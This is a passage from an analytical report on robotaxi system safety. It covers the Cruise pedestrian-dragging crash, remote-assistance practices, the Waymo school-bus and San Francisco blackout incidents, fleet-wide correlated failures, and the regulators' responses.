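A quarter of a second before impact, another part of the software had started braking the robotaxi because something occupied the space in front of it. It could brake without identifying the object, a kind of fallback that Uber's car lacked in Tempe. Moments later, the collision software concluded from a faulty track that the impact was at the side. Comparing the two results could have revealed the contradiction. The failure therefore also involved how the parts shared information, though Exponent's public report blacks out too much of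 the collision logic to show whether such a comparison was possible.

Testing the pullover by itself would not have revealed this problem. Engineers might simulate a side impact and check that the car stops in the outermost lane. The car could pass every time because the test supplies the correct collision type. On the road, the collision type comes from the same tracking software that may have just lost a pedestrian, so the fallback acts on the software's mistake. The wheel sensors could still trigger the stop that ended the dragging because they did not depend on that tracking.

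Better perception would make such mistakes rarer, but a person is most likely to be too close for the sensors to detect properly during a collision. The fallback should therefore do as little harm as possible when perception is wrong. Koopman recommends waiting briefly for remote staff to assess the scene. Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds. According to a Cruise employee's interview notes, one of them saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood", and another saw that the car was already pulling over.

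Waiting has risks too. Suppose staying in the lane for 30 seconds carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of another serious crash, and that such a crash would be as bad as dragging someone. Moving immediately is safer only if the chance that someone is under the car is below 1 in 100,000. When the car has just hit what may be a person, its software can hardly justify an estimate that low. On a motorway, waiting could be much more dangerous, so the right choice might be different.

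### The recall and the rules since

The recall covered 950 units of Cruise's driverless software. Cruise said that with the update, the car would have stayed still after the October collision. The recall filing does not mention correcting the map or requiring the car to wait for remote staff.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that, with the original software, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. The chance of at least one such collision in five million miles was about 5% if the true rate was one per 100 million miles, and about 39% if it was one per 10 million. The crash therefore makes the higher rates in Cruise's range more plausible, though a single event is weak evidence.

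California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It questioned whether the cars could respond safely in incidents involving pedestrians, and accused Cruise of failing to disclose the pullover at their first meeting. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the federal investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations. The update therefore never had a long record in driverless service.

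Regulators have said more about how a car should reach a minimal risk condition than about what it should do next. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed specifications for that step in the European, German, Swiss or American rules they reviewed. Under EU rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave the condition only once its own checks, a human operator, or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. The stricter ISO 23793-1, from 2024, always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes driving.

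Neither rule would clearly have prevented the dragging. A self-check based on the same faulty track could have found the path clear. Cruise also told regulators that the collision had triggered a manoeuvre to the side of the road, so the robotaxi's first stop was apparently not its minimal risk condition. Rules about leaving that condition may not apply to a car that has not yet reached it.

The United Nations documents on automated driving use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". A proposed amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one of the documents' tables. According to GlobalAutoRegs' record of a March 2026 meeting, the drafts relied heavily on monitoring vehicles in service, in addition to the safety case.

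Such monitoring could miss a harmful fallback if manufacturers have to report only failures to reach the final state. In April 2026, SAE proposed revising the reporting rules for such failures. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, SAE's reason was that the rules did not require a report when a vehicle stopped in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other road users on the way. Cruise's robotaxi eventually reached a stable stop, so the dragging might not have counted as a failed fallback under those rules, although a crash with injuries could still be reportable on other grounds.

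## Remote assistants and fleet operators as part of the system

The components of a driverless taxi system include people who are not in the car but affect how it drives. Remote assistants respond to the car's requests for guidance, and other employees decide how many cars are on the road, which software they run and which streets they avoid.

This table gives a simplified STPA control structure for a driverless taxi service.

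| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Permits, limits on fleet size, recalls | Reports of crashes and stranded cars |
| Software release team | New software for the whole fleet | Trip logs, records of assistance sessions |
| Fleet operations | Number of cars in service, closed areas, staff per shift | Positions of the cars, length of the queue for help, calls from police and firefighters |
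| Remote assistant | Answers and suggested paths for one car | Camera images, the car's request |
| ADS | Steering, braking and acceleration | Sensor data, the assistant's answers |

The assistant's answers act as both commands and feedback. A suggested path works like a command, which the ADS can check for obstacles before following. An answer to a question about the scene works like feedback, because it changes the process model, the picture of the world that the ADS uses for such checks.

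### Advice and remote driving

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice. In remote driving, that person steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies which of the two they use. The table combines the seven replies, including one from the driverless truck operator Aurora (2026), with figures from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office. Delays are one-way, in milliseconds.

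| Company | What remote staff can do | Where they work | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve manoeuvres | Michigan | 100 to 140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest a path | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 |
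| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, drive at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 for US centres, 250 for those abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest paths | United States | At worst 333 |

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that described remote driving as part of its service. Its staff may take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and everything else has failed. This lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has a tool that comes close to remote driving. A specialist can use it to prompt a car that has stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

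Working conditions also vary. Staff at Aurora work 12-hour shifts, while those at May Mobility work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

Of the seven companies, only Waymo gave staffing numbers. *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. About half of the assistants are in the Philippines. The ratio is rough, because some cars are parked or charging and each assistant handles only the types of request they have trained for. Waymo's cars provide over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each assistant on duty. But all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars request help, so outsiders cannot calculate how busy the assistants are.

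The companies argue that assistance is only advice and that the car remains responsible for driving safely. The ADS handles everything urgent, including avoiding collisions, so it never depends on a person reacting in time. It can also reject bad suggestions. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe even if nobody answers a request, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant replies. In 2025 Waymo had an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, check its programme against the industry's best practice for remote assistance.

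Transmission delay should matter less for remote assistance than for remote driving. Markey's office cites 2019 research by Neumeier and colleagues, which suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers about 4 metres, can make remote driving dangerous. But the office acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. Motional says that its staff usually advise cars that are stationary or moving very slowly. A person also needs seconds to understand a scene, so the extra tenth of a second added by placing assistants in the Philippines should rarely matter.

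However, the companies' argument depends on the assumptions that a car can recognise bad advice and that it does no harm while it waits for an answer. Incidents in Austin and San Francisco cast doubt on both.

### A school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo did, but there was no crash.

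The incident came a month after Waymo recalled its software over school buses, and federal regulators began to re-examine that fix in November, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

The NTSB released its account on 3 March 2026 as preliminary information and does not appear to have published further findings. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes too far, because the NTSB has not yet determined a cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

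The NTSB does not describe what the assistant could see. Waymo's assistants take requests from a shared pool and typically spend only seconds on each, rather than following a car through its trip, so this one had probably not watched the bus pull up. Three cars passed between the Waymo and the bus and might have briefly hidden the stop arms. The flashing lights could have looked unlit in a still image taken between flashes. Seeing other drivers go past might also have led the assistant to think that the bus was not loading. Investigators will have to establish whether any of this mattered.

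Markey's office asked whether the assistant had seen outdated information because of a slow connection. A delay of a few hundred milliseconds probably does not explain the assistant's answer, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove off. The assistant was in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain it either.

The wording of the question may have contributed, because it combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Separate questions would have given the software a better chance of noticing a mistake. For instance, if the car had already identified a school bus, the answer "not a school bus" would have revealed a disagreement. The NTSB does not say whether the assistant could answer "not sure".

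It is harder to explain why a car that had stopped correctly then proceeded because of one answer from a remote assistant. A car can check a suggested path with its own sensors. But it presumably requests help with a bus because its software can't reliably interpret the sensor data, so it has little to check the answer against. Requesting help would also be pointless if the answer could never change what the car does.

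The car should weigh an assistant's answer against its own earlier estimate of the chance that the bus is loading. Suppose assistants answer such questions wrongly 1 time in 100, whether or not the signals are active. The table shows the chance that the bus is loading given that one or two assistants have answered "No".

| Car's own estimate that the bus is loading | After one "No" | After two independent "No" answers |
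|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 50% | 1% |

A car that was 90% sure should therefore stay where it is after a single "No", even from a very reliable assistant. A second opinion would help less if both assistants looked at the same obstructed view, because they might well make the same mistake. Asking twice also takes more of the assistants' time.

None of the seven companies' letters gives an error rate for remote staff, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with real numbers. Waymo does measure its assistants' correctness and how long they take. It immediately decertifies those who make mistakes and retrains them before they return to work.

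The assistant apparently gave a wrong answer, so the incident is not a clear interaction accident. But it shows that a car can follow unsafe advice when the advice is about the facts rather than the path. If nobody had answered, the car might have stayed put, or it might have passed the bus anyway, as other Waymo cars had done in Austin.

Remote staff can also make a car safer. Eleven days later, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and stopped in its lane. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that an assistant in Novi called emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. This resembles the brief wait for remote staff that Koopman recommended after the Cruise crash. However, Waymo told Markey in a letter that its cars should pull over after detecting a collision,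 with or without an assistant's confirmation, so a person may not always get to look before the car moves.

### When requests arrive faster than answers

A company can plan its staffing by multiplying the number of requests by the time each one takes. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 needs help once an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds of an assistant's time, the fleet creates 30,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to keep 8.3 assistants busy.

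The company needs more than nine assistants, because requests sometimes arrive close together. If they arrive at random and the handling time varies around 30 seconds, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about 34 seconds with nine assistants on duty. With 12, the average wait drops to between one and two seconds.

Now suppose something makes each car need help six times an hour. The 12 assistants can clear 1,440 requests an hour, but 6,000 arrive, so the backlog grows by 4,560 an hour, or 76 a minute.

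If cars stood still while they waited, the backlog would grow more and more slowly, because a waiting car sends no new requests. After ten minutes, about 480 cars would be standing still. The number would level off at around 760, because the 240 cars still moving would produce 1,440 requests an hour, which is all the assistants can handle.

The queue is certain to clear eventually only if the average stays below 1.44 requests per car per hour. A company could therefore run for years at one request per car per hour, and get through several small disruptions, without seeing how badly the system performs above that threshold.

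To keep up with six requests an hour, the company would need more than 50 assistants. Alternatively, it could take three quarters of the cars off the road, let cars proceed without an answer, or find a way to answer the same question for many cars at once. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary, which ties the size of the fleet to the number of people supporting it.

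Planning remote assistance around average demand works best when cars need help for unrelated reasons, but in a power cut hundreds of cars need help at the same moment for the same reason.

### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power after a fire at a substation, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

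The following timeline combines a regulatory filing by Waymo (2026) with the city's account in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) and Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12 p.m. | Traffic lights start to go dark, and Waymo's cars cope without notable problems |
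| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports to the city about Waymo's cars reach their peak |

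The cars waited for answers, as Waymo had designed them to. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the state's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually continued by itself. Some hearing summaries give the number of stops as the number of cars. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but many cars must have stopped more than once. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times.

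Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings did not involve a long stop. But the city identified 42 incidents with automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In some of the 42, the vehicles blocked emergency vehicles. The city believes it undercounted because its staff had more urgent work than filing reports.

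City dispatchers had trouble even telling Waymo about the stopped cars. They called its hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo blamed the surge in assistance requests for its slow responses to both the hotline and the cars. The surge that stopped the cars thus also hindered the reports that could have shown Waymo where they were causing trouble, and the mayor's text messages served as an improvised substitute.

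An earlier warning came during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. His view is mostly persuasive, since the cars followed their rules and nobody has reported that the assistants gave wrong answers. But the rule that made the cars wait was also part of their design, and it worked only as long as the staff could keep up. The outage is therefore a better example of an interaction accident than the Tempe or Cruise crashes. It would be a perfect example if Waymo had as many assistants as its plans required, but the company has not published those plans.

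The outage also weakens the argument that a car is safe even if no remote assistant answers it. A single car waiting at a dark junction is in little danger and may only annoy the drivers behind it, but hundreds of waiting cars can block a city. Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, assistants may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if they handle every request separately.

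Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole area as having lost power, so that cars there send fewer requests. This effectively replaces hundreds of answers with one, which should greatly shorten the queue. But if someone marks the wrong area or forgets to remove the mark, the mistake could affect every car there. These changes also deal only with dark signals, whereas an earthquake could produce many different questions at once.

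Taking cars off the road is a more general solution, but the timing of the reports to the city suggests that it works slowly. Waymo also told the March hearing that it had no figure available for the number of extra staff it had hired to handle surges, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

### Rules on remote operation

The United States had no federal standard for remote assistance when Markey's office published its report. The office announced that Markey would introduce a bill covering where assistants work, their qualifications, delays and reporting. For driverless trucks, the proposed BUILD America 250 Act would require all remote staff to be in the United States, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026).

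Keeping remote staff in the United States may improve security, and it would ensure they know American road rules. But it would not have prevented the Austin incident, because the assistant was already in Michigan. In San Francisco, the number of requests mattered far more than the assistants' location.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules adopted on 28 April 2026, some of which take effect later. The rules set licensing and training standards for remote drivers and assistants. The rules also require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. When officials close off an emergency zone electronically, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.

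To meet the 30-second limit in another blackout, a company will need enough staff for the worst hour, or a hotline team that does not also answer requests from cars. The DMV announced no similar limit on how long a car may wait for an assistant. If staffing falls behind, however, the department can now restrict the size of a company's fleet. Under the previous rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit.

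Companies must also report "immobilizations", which California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes as stops in an active traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it away, either on the spot or remotely. A car that waits ten minutes for an answer and then drives on does not qualify, so the definition would leave out more than 96% of the long stops during the outage. California's utilities commission collects figures on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo treats its regular figures as confidential and released those for the outage voluntarily. The new immobilization reports must at least state whether several of a company's cars were stuck at the same time.

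## Hazards that arise in traffic from many robotaxis

One stopped robotaxi is usually a nuisance, but hundreds stopped together can block traffic across a city, as happened in San Francisco during the December 2025 power cut. To analyse such hazards, engineers have to treat the traffic as the system and each car as one component. The other components include human drivers, police officers and road crews, whose behaviour no company has specified.

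A traffic-level hazard is a danger in traffic that no single car's crash record shows. For example, a robotaxi might brake sharply for a plastic bag, and the driver behind might swerve around the robotaxi and hit a cyclist. American reporting rules cover crashes that an automated car contributed to without touching anyone, but the operating company can report only the crashes it learns about.

### A thousand drivers and a thousand copies

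Suppose 1,000 people each drive past a confusingly marked lane closure, and each has a 1% chance of driving into it. On average, ten will do so. If their mistakes are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, so the number will nearly always be between 2 and 20.

If 1,000 exact copies of one program replace the drivers, and there is a 1% chance that the company has released a version that misreads this closure, the average is still ten. But the actual number is either zero or 1,000, and the standard deviation is 99.

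Real robotaxis fall between these extremes because each approaches from a slightly different position and behind different vehicles. If each of n cars has a chance p of making a mistake, and the mistakes of any two cars have a correlation of ρ, the variance in the number of mistakes is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. Even a correlation of 0.05 raises the standard deviation from 3 to 22.

Clustering of mistakes matters when the harm grows faster than the number of cars. A city can deal with ten stopped cars spread over a month, but not with 1,000 in one evening. If each mistake does its own separate harm, clustering matters little because the expected total is the same.

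Waymo's freeway incidents in 2026 clustered on a smaller scale. Its recall documents list 24 incidents between April and November in which its cars entered freeway construction zones or closed lanes. At least 15 happened on three days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers the April and May incidents, Waymo estimated that all 3,871 recalled cars had the defect.

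Shared software would explain this, but the cars on each of those days may also have encountered the same badly marked closure, which could have confused human drivers too. To distinguish between the two explanations, investigators would need to know how many Waymo cars handled the same closures correctly and how many human drivers drove into them.

Two other recalls concerned behaviour shared across the fleet. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. Flooding is particularly likely to make many cars err at the same time, because a storm puts many cars with the same flaw in the same situation. SFist (2026) reported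 that Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas in May 2026 because of extreme weather, and paused freeway trips in several cities a day later.

Shared software also lets a company correct every copy within days, which is impossible with human drivers. Waymo started installing its construction-zone update on 16 June 2026 and finished by 29 June. But a bad update can spread just as quickly, and an update may fix only part of the problem. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that when NHTSA reopened the school-bus question in November, most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

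Releasing an update to a few cars first limits the damage, but it may not reveal a rare problem. If 50 cars each drive 100 miles a day, they will take 20 days on average to encounter a situation that occurs once in 100,000 miles. A fleet of 1,000 cars would encounter it about once a day.

### Braking that other drivers do not expect

A robotaxi can brake lawfully and still contribute to a crash. At 50 km/h, a driver following one second behind a robotaxi has a gap of about 14 metres. If the robotaxi brakes at 8 m/s² and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking equally hard, the driver hits the stopped robotaxi at about 38 km/h. If the robotaxi brakes at only 3 m/s², the same driver stops in time.

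If a robotaxi brakes hard without need and the car behind hits it, the driver behind would usually be legally at fault for following too closely. But many people follow that closely, so a planner that often brakes this way makes traffic more dangerous even if the robotaxi is never at fault.

Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them (68%) another vehicle rear-ended the test car. That share can't show whether automated cars are hit from behind unusually often, because it also rises when they avoid other kinds of crashes. If human-driven cars have ten crashes per million miles and are hit from behind in three of them, automated cars that are hit from behind just as often but avoid most other crashes might have only four. Rear-end crashes would then make up 75% of their crashes, compared with 30% for human-driven cars.

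Studies that compare rates are more informative. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, which covered 56.7 million driverless miles. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% less frequent than in the human benchmark, and those involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent. Rear-end collisions showed no significant reduction, but no crash type was significantly more frequent than in the benchmark.

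Waymo's cars therefore probably do not lead to many extra rear-end injuries, though their braking might cancel out part of the benefit expected from such attentive driving. The comparison is less reliable for minor bumps, because human drivers often do not report them.

Insurance claims measure this effect even less well. In a 2024 study with the insurer Swiss Re, Di Lillo and colleagues found that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles. The study counted liability claims, which people make against the party they hold responsible. When someone rear-ends a Waymo car, the claim normally goes to that person's insurer, so it would not appear in Waymo's figures.

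### Waves in a line of cars

Braking also affects drivers further back. Each driver in a line reacts to the car ahead, and a small change in speed can grow or shrink as it passes down the line. A line of cars is string stable if no disturbance grows from one car to the next.

A simple model shows how this depends on the cars' design. Let a car's acceleration be

a = k(g − τv) + c(u − v),

where g is the gap to the car ahead, v is the car's own speed and u is the speed of the car ahead. The car tries to keep a gap of τ seconds. The constants k and c determine how strongly it reacts to an error in the gap and to a difference in speed. If the leading car's speed oscillates, the next car's speed oscillates too, and the line is string stable if the second oscillation is never larger than the first. For this model, that requires

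kτ² + 2cτ ≥ 2.

With k = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the cars need a gap of at least 1.7 seconds. At a gap of one second, an oscillation that repeats every 35 seconds grows by about 5.6% per car, so a 2 km/h variation in speed becomes 6 km/h after 20 cars and about 30 km/h after 50. At a gap of two seconds, the same variation shrinks to 0.6 km/h after 20 cars.

An engineer who tested one of these cars behind a single leader might not notice a problem, because the car would follow smoothly in both versions and the wave would grow by only 5.6%. Whether the wave grows is a property of the line of cars, although engineers can calculate it from the design of a single car.

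Longer gaps between cars reduce the number a lane can carry. At 90 km/h, a lane of cars five metres long can carry about 3,000 cars an hour with one-second gaps but only about 1,600 with two-second gaps. Other drivers are also more likely to cut in when gaps are longer.

Human drivers amplify waves in traffic too. *Traffic jams without bottlenecks* (Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which 22 people were asked to drive at a steady speed around a 230-metre circular track. Stop-and-go waves appeared without any obstacle or accident.

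In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2018), Stern and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with more than 20 cars, one of which was under automated speed control. They found that this car could damp the waves by driving at a steadier speed instead of copying every speed change ahead. The whole group braked less often and used up to 40% less fuel. However, nobody on the track could change lanes to fill the gap that opened in front of the automated car, as drivers on a freeway would.

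Other automated systems have made traffic waves worse. In *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?*, Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 models with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. They concluded that all seven were string unstable, meaning that a change in speed can grow as it passes back through a line of cars. In a test with a line of identical cars, a 6 mph change in speed at the front grew to 25 mph, at which point the last car's system disengaged.

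Those cars had driver-assistance systems, so the result does not show how robotaxis would behave. But together the two experiments show that automation can damp or amplify waves, depending on the controller's design. A robotaxi company could measure which effect its controller has before putting thousands of cars on freeways.

### Fire crews, police and road workers

Traffic lights and lane markings follow published standards, but people directing traffic improvise. They wave, park a fire engine across the road or put out a few cones, and expect drivers to understand.

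By August 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department had recorded 55 cases of driverless cars interfering with its work that year, including cars that blocked fire station driveways. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often human drivers do the same, but firefighters can tell a human driver to move.

San Francisco thought there were many more unplanned robotaxi stops than had been reported. In a passage that the California State Assembly quotes, the city explained that most reports came from late at night, when few people are around to notice a stopped car, and that many witnesses would not think to call 911. The reports were concentrated on downtown streets, at intersections and on streets with public transport or cycle routes. They were also concentrated on the 12% of streets where more than 68% of severe or fatal injury crashes occur. This pattern could partly reflect where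 robotaxis drive most, so it doesn't prove that these streets cause more stops.

On freeways, robotaxis encounter road crews and the highway patrol at much higher speeds. Waymo coordinated its freeway launch with the California Highway Patrol and Arizona's Department of Public Safety, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. Problems still occurred in 2026. This timeline combines Waymo's filing on the construction-zone recall with press reports, including Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

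| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp closure signs into construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to return to freeways with new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
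| 9 November | Three cars enter a closure on US 101 near Burlingame |
| 10 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) bars Waymo from the state's freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files recalls over closed lanes and manual traffic control |

Waymo said the May incidents happened because its software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or did both. The filing does not identify those hazards. A car should normally avoid hazards, but a planner that ranks a slow lorry as more dangerous than a row of cones, for example, may steer between the cones into a lane where people are working.

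The June update improved recognition of construction zones, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in such a zone. Waymo also improved its handling of closures it knew about in advance and gave remote assistants more ability to help. There were still 11 incidents in the 40 days to 9 November, compared with the 13 the filing describes in the 38 days to 18 May. The fleet had grown, so the update may still have helped, but nobody outside Waymo can tell without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period.

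Waymo emphasised that the Highway 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). This does not show that the risk was low, because a car can pass through a closed lane many times without harm before it meets a worker who has stepped away from a truck. Human drivers also enter work zones, and about 900 people a year die in work-zone crashes in the United States, but these figures do not allow a comparison of rates between human drivers and robotaxis.

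The DMV restricted Waymo's freeway driving, which it judged an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the company's cars repeatedly entered active construction zones. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo then halted freeway trips everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. As of late November, it had no final remedy for its recall over closed lanes, which covers all 4,488 of its driverless cars.

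The recall over manual traffic control followed a collision. Claims Journal reports that a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions at an intersection, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo completed an update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

The published accounts do not explain the software's logic, but the problem resembles the earlier example of a cyclist hidden by a parked lorry. A human driver whom an officer has told to stop will usually wait until the officer waves them on, even if a bus passes between them. A car that obeys the signal only while it can detect it could drive off once the bus blocks its view. This could cause a crash even though the officer and the car each acted reasonably by their own rules.

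The officer also gets less feedback from a driverless car than from a human driver, who can nod or make eye contact. The officer may not find out that the car has misread a signal until it moves.

### Safer traffic around robotaxis

Robotaxis could also make the surrounding traffic safer. When a robotaxi avoids a collision with another vehicle, it protects the people in that vehicle too. Rivers cites Waymo's September 2026 claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A robotaxi that keeps to the speed limit on a single-lane street also keeps the cars behind it from speeding, and one with a well-designed controller may reduce stop-and-go waves.

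The crash studies directly support the first of these benefits. To test the others, researchers would have to count all crashes on streets with many robotaxis, including crashes that didn't involve a robotaxi, and compare the trend with that on similar streets with few robotaxis.

A study of whether robotaxis make other drivers more likely to crash would need a lot of data. Suppose an area would have 2,000 injury crashes a year with only human drivers, and robotaxis that crash 80% less often replace 5% of the traffic. If the remaining drivers are unaffected, the area should have about 80 fewer crashes. If the robotaxis make those drivers 2% more likely to crash, that adds about 38. But the annual total would vary by about 45 from chance alone, so one year of data from one area would not be enough to detect the difference.

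Near misses are much more common than crashes, and robotaxis already carry sensors that can detect the traffic behind them. Companies could publish how often following drivers have to brake hard or swerve. For comparison, they could collect the same data from human-driven cars with the same sensors on the same routes. Regulators would also need freeway miles, the number of work zones passed, and the time and place of every long stop. They could then see whether errors cluster and whether an update has reduced them.

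### Analysing a system that nobody owns

In engineering, a system of systems is a set of systems that work together but remain independent. According to Maier's *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (1998), it differs from an ordinary large system in that its parts can operate usefully by themselves and different organisations manage them for their own purposes. City traffic has both features, so no designer can simply assign requirements to every part.

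An analyst can still apply STPA. For a closed freeway lane, the safety constraint is that no vehicle enters while people are working there. The control structure includes the road crew, the highway patrol, the robotaxi company, its cars and the human drivers. Drawing it raises questions about feedback, such as whether the crew tells the company about the closure before the first car arrives and, if one car enters by mistake, how quickly the other cars receive that information.

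If the first of several cars reported its mistake within a minute, the company could steer the rest of the fleet away from the closure, an opportunity that human drivers do not have. Waymo's filing does not give the time between the seven entries on 18 May, so it is unclear how many a warning could have prevented.

Simulation can help with effects that depend on the number of robotaxis, such as traffic waves and blockages. Engineers can run hundreds of copies of the driving software among simulated human drivers and count every crash, whichever vehicles are involved. The result depends on how realistically the simulated people react to robotaxis. The simulation must also include disturbances that affect many cars at once, such as a storm or a faulty map, because simulating only independent errors would hide how failures cluster.

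American authorities share the job of enforcing any constraint the analysis produces, but none is clearly responsible for the total effect. NHTSA oversees recalls of defective vehicles and equipment. California police can now cite a robotaxi company for its vehicles' traffic violations (California Insider, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). Local emergency officials can order robotaxis out of an area. Road agencies decide where to put traffic cones, usually with human drivers in mind.

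The DMV comes closest to regulating traffic-level safety in California. In its November order, it responded to a pattern across a fleet without waiting for an injury. But the DMV regulates through permits for individual companies, so two fleets could each be acceptable alone and still block each other at the same junctions without either breaching its permit.

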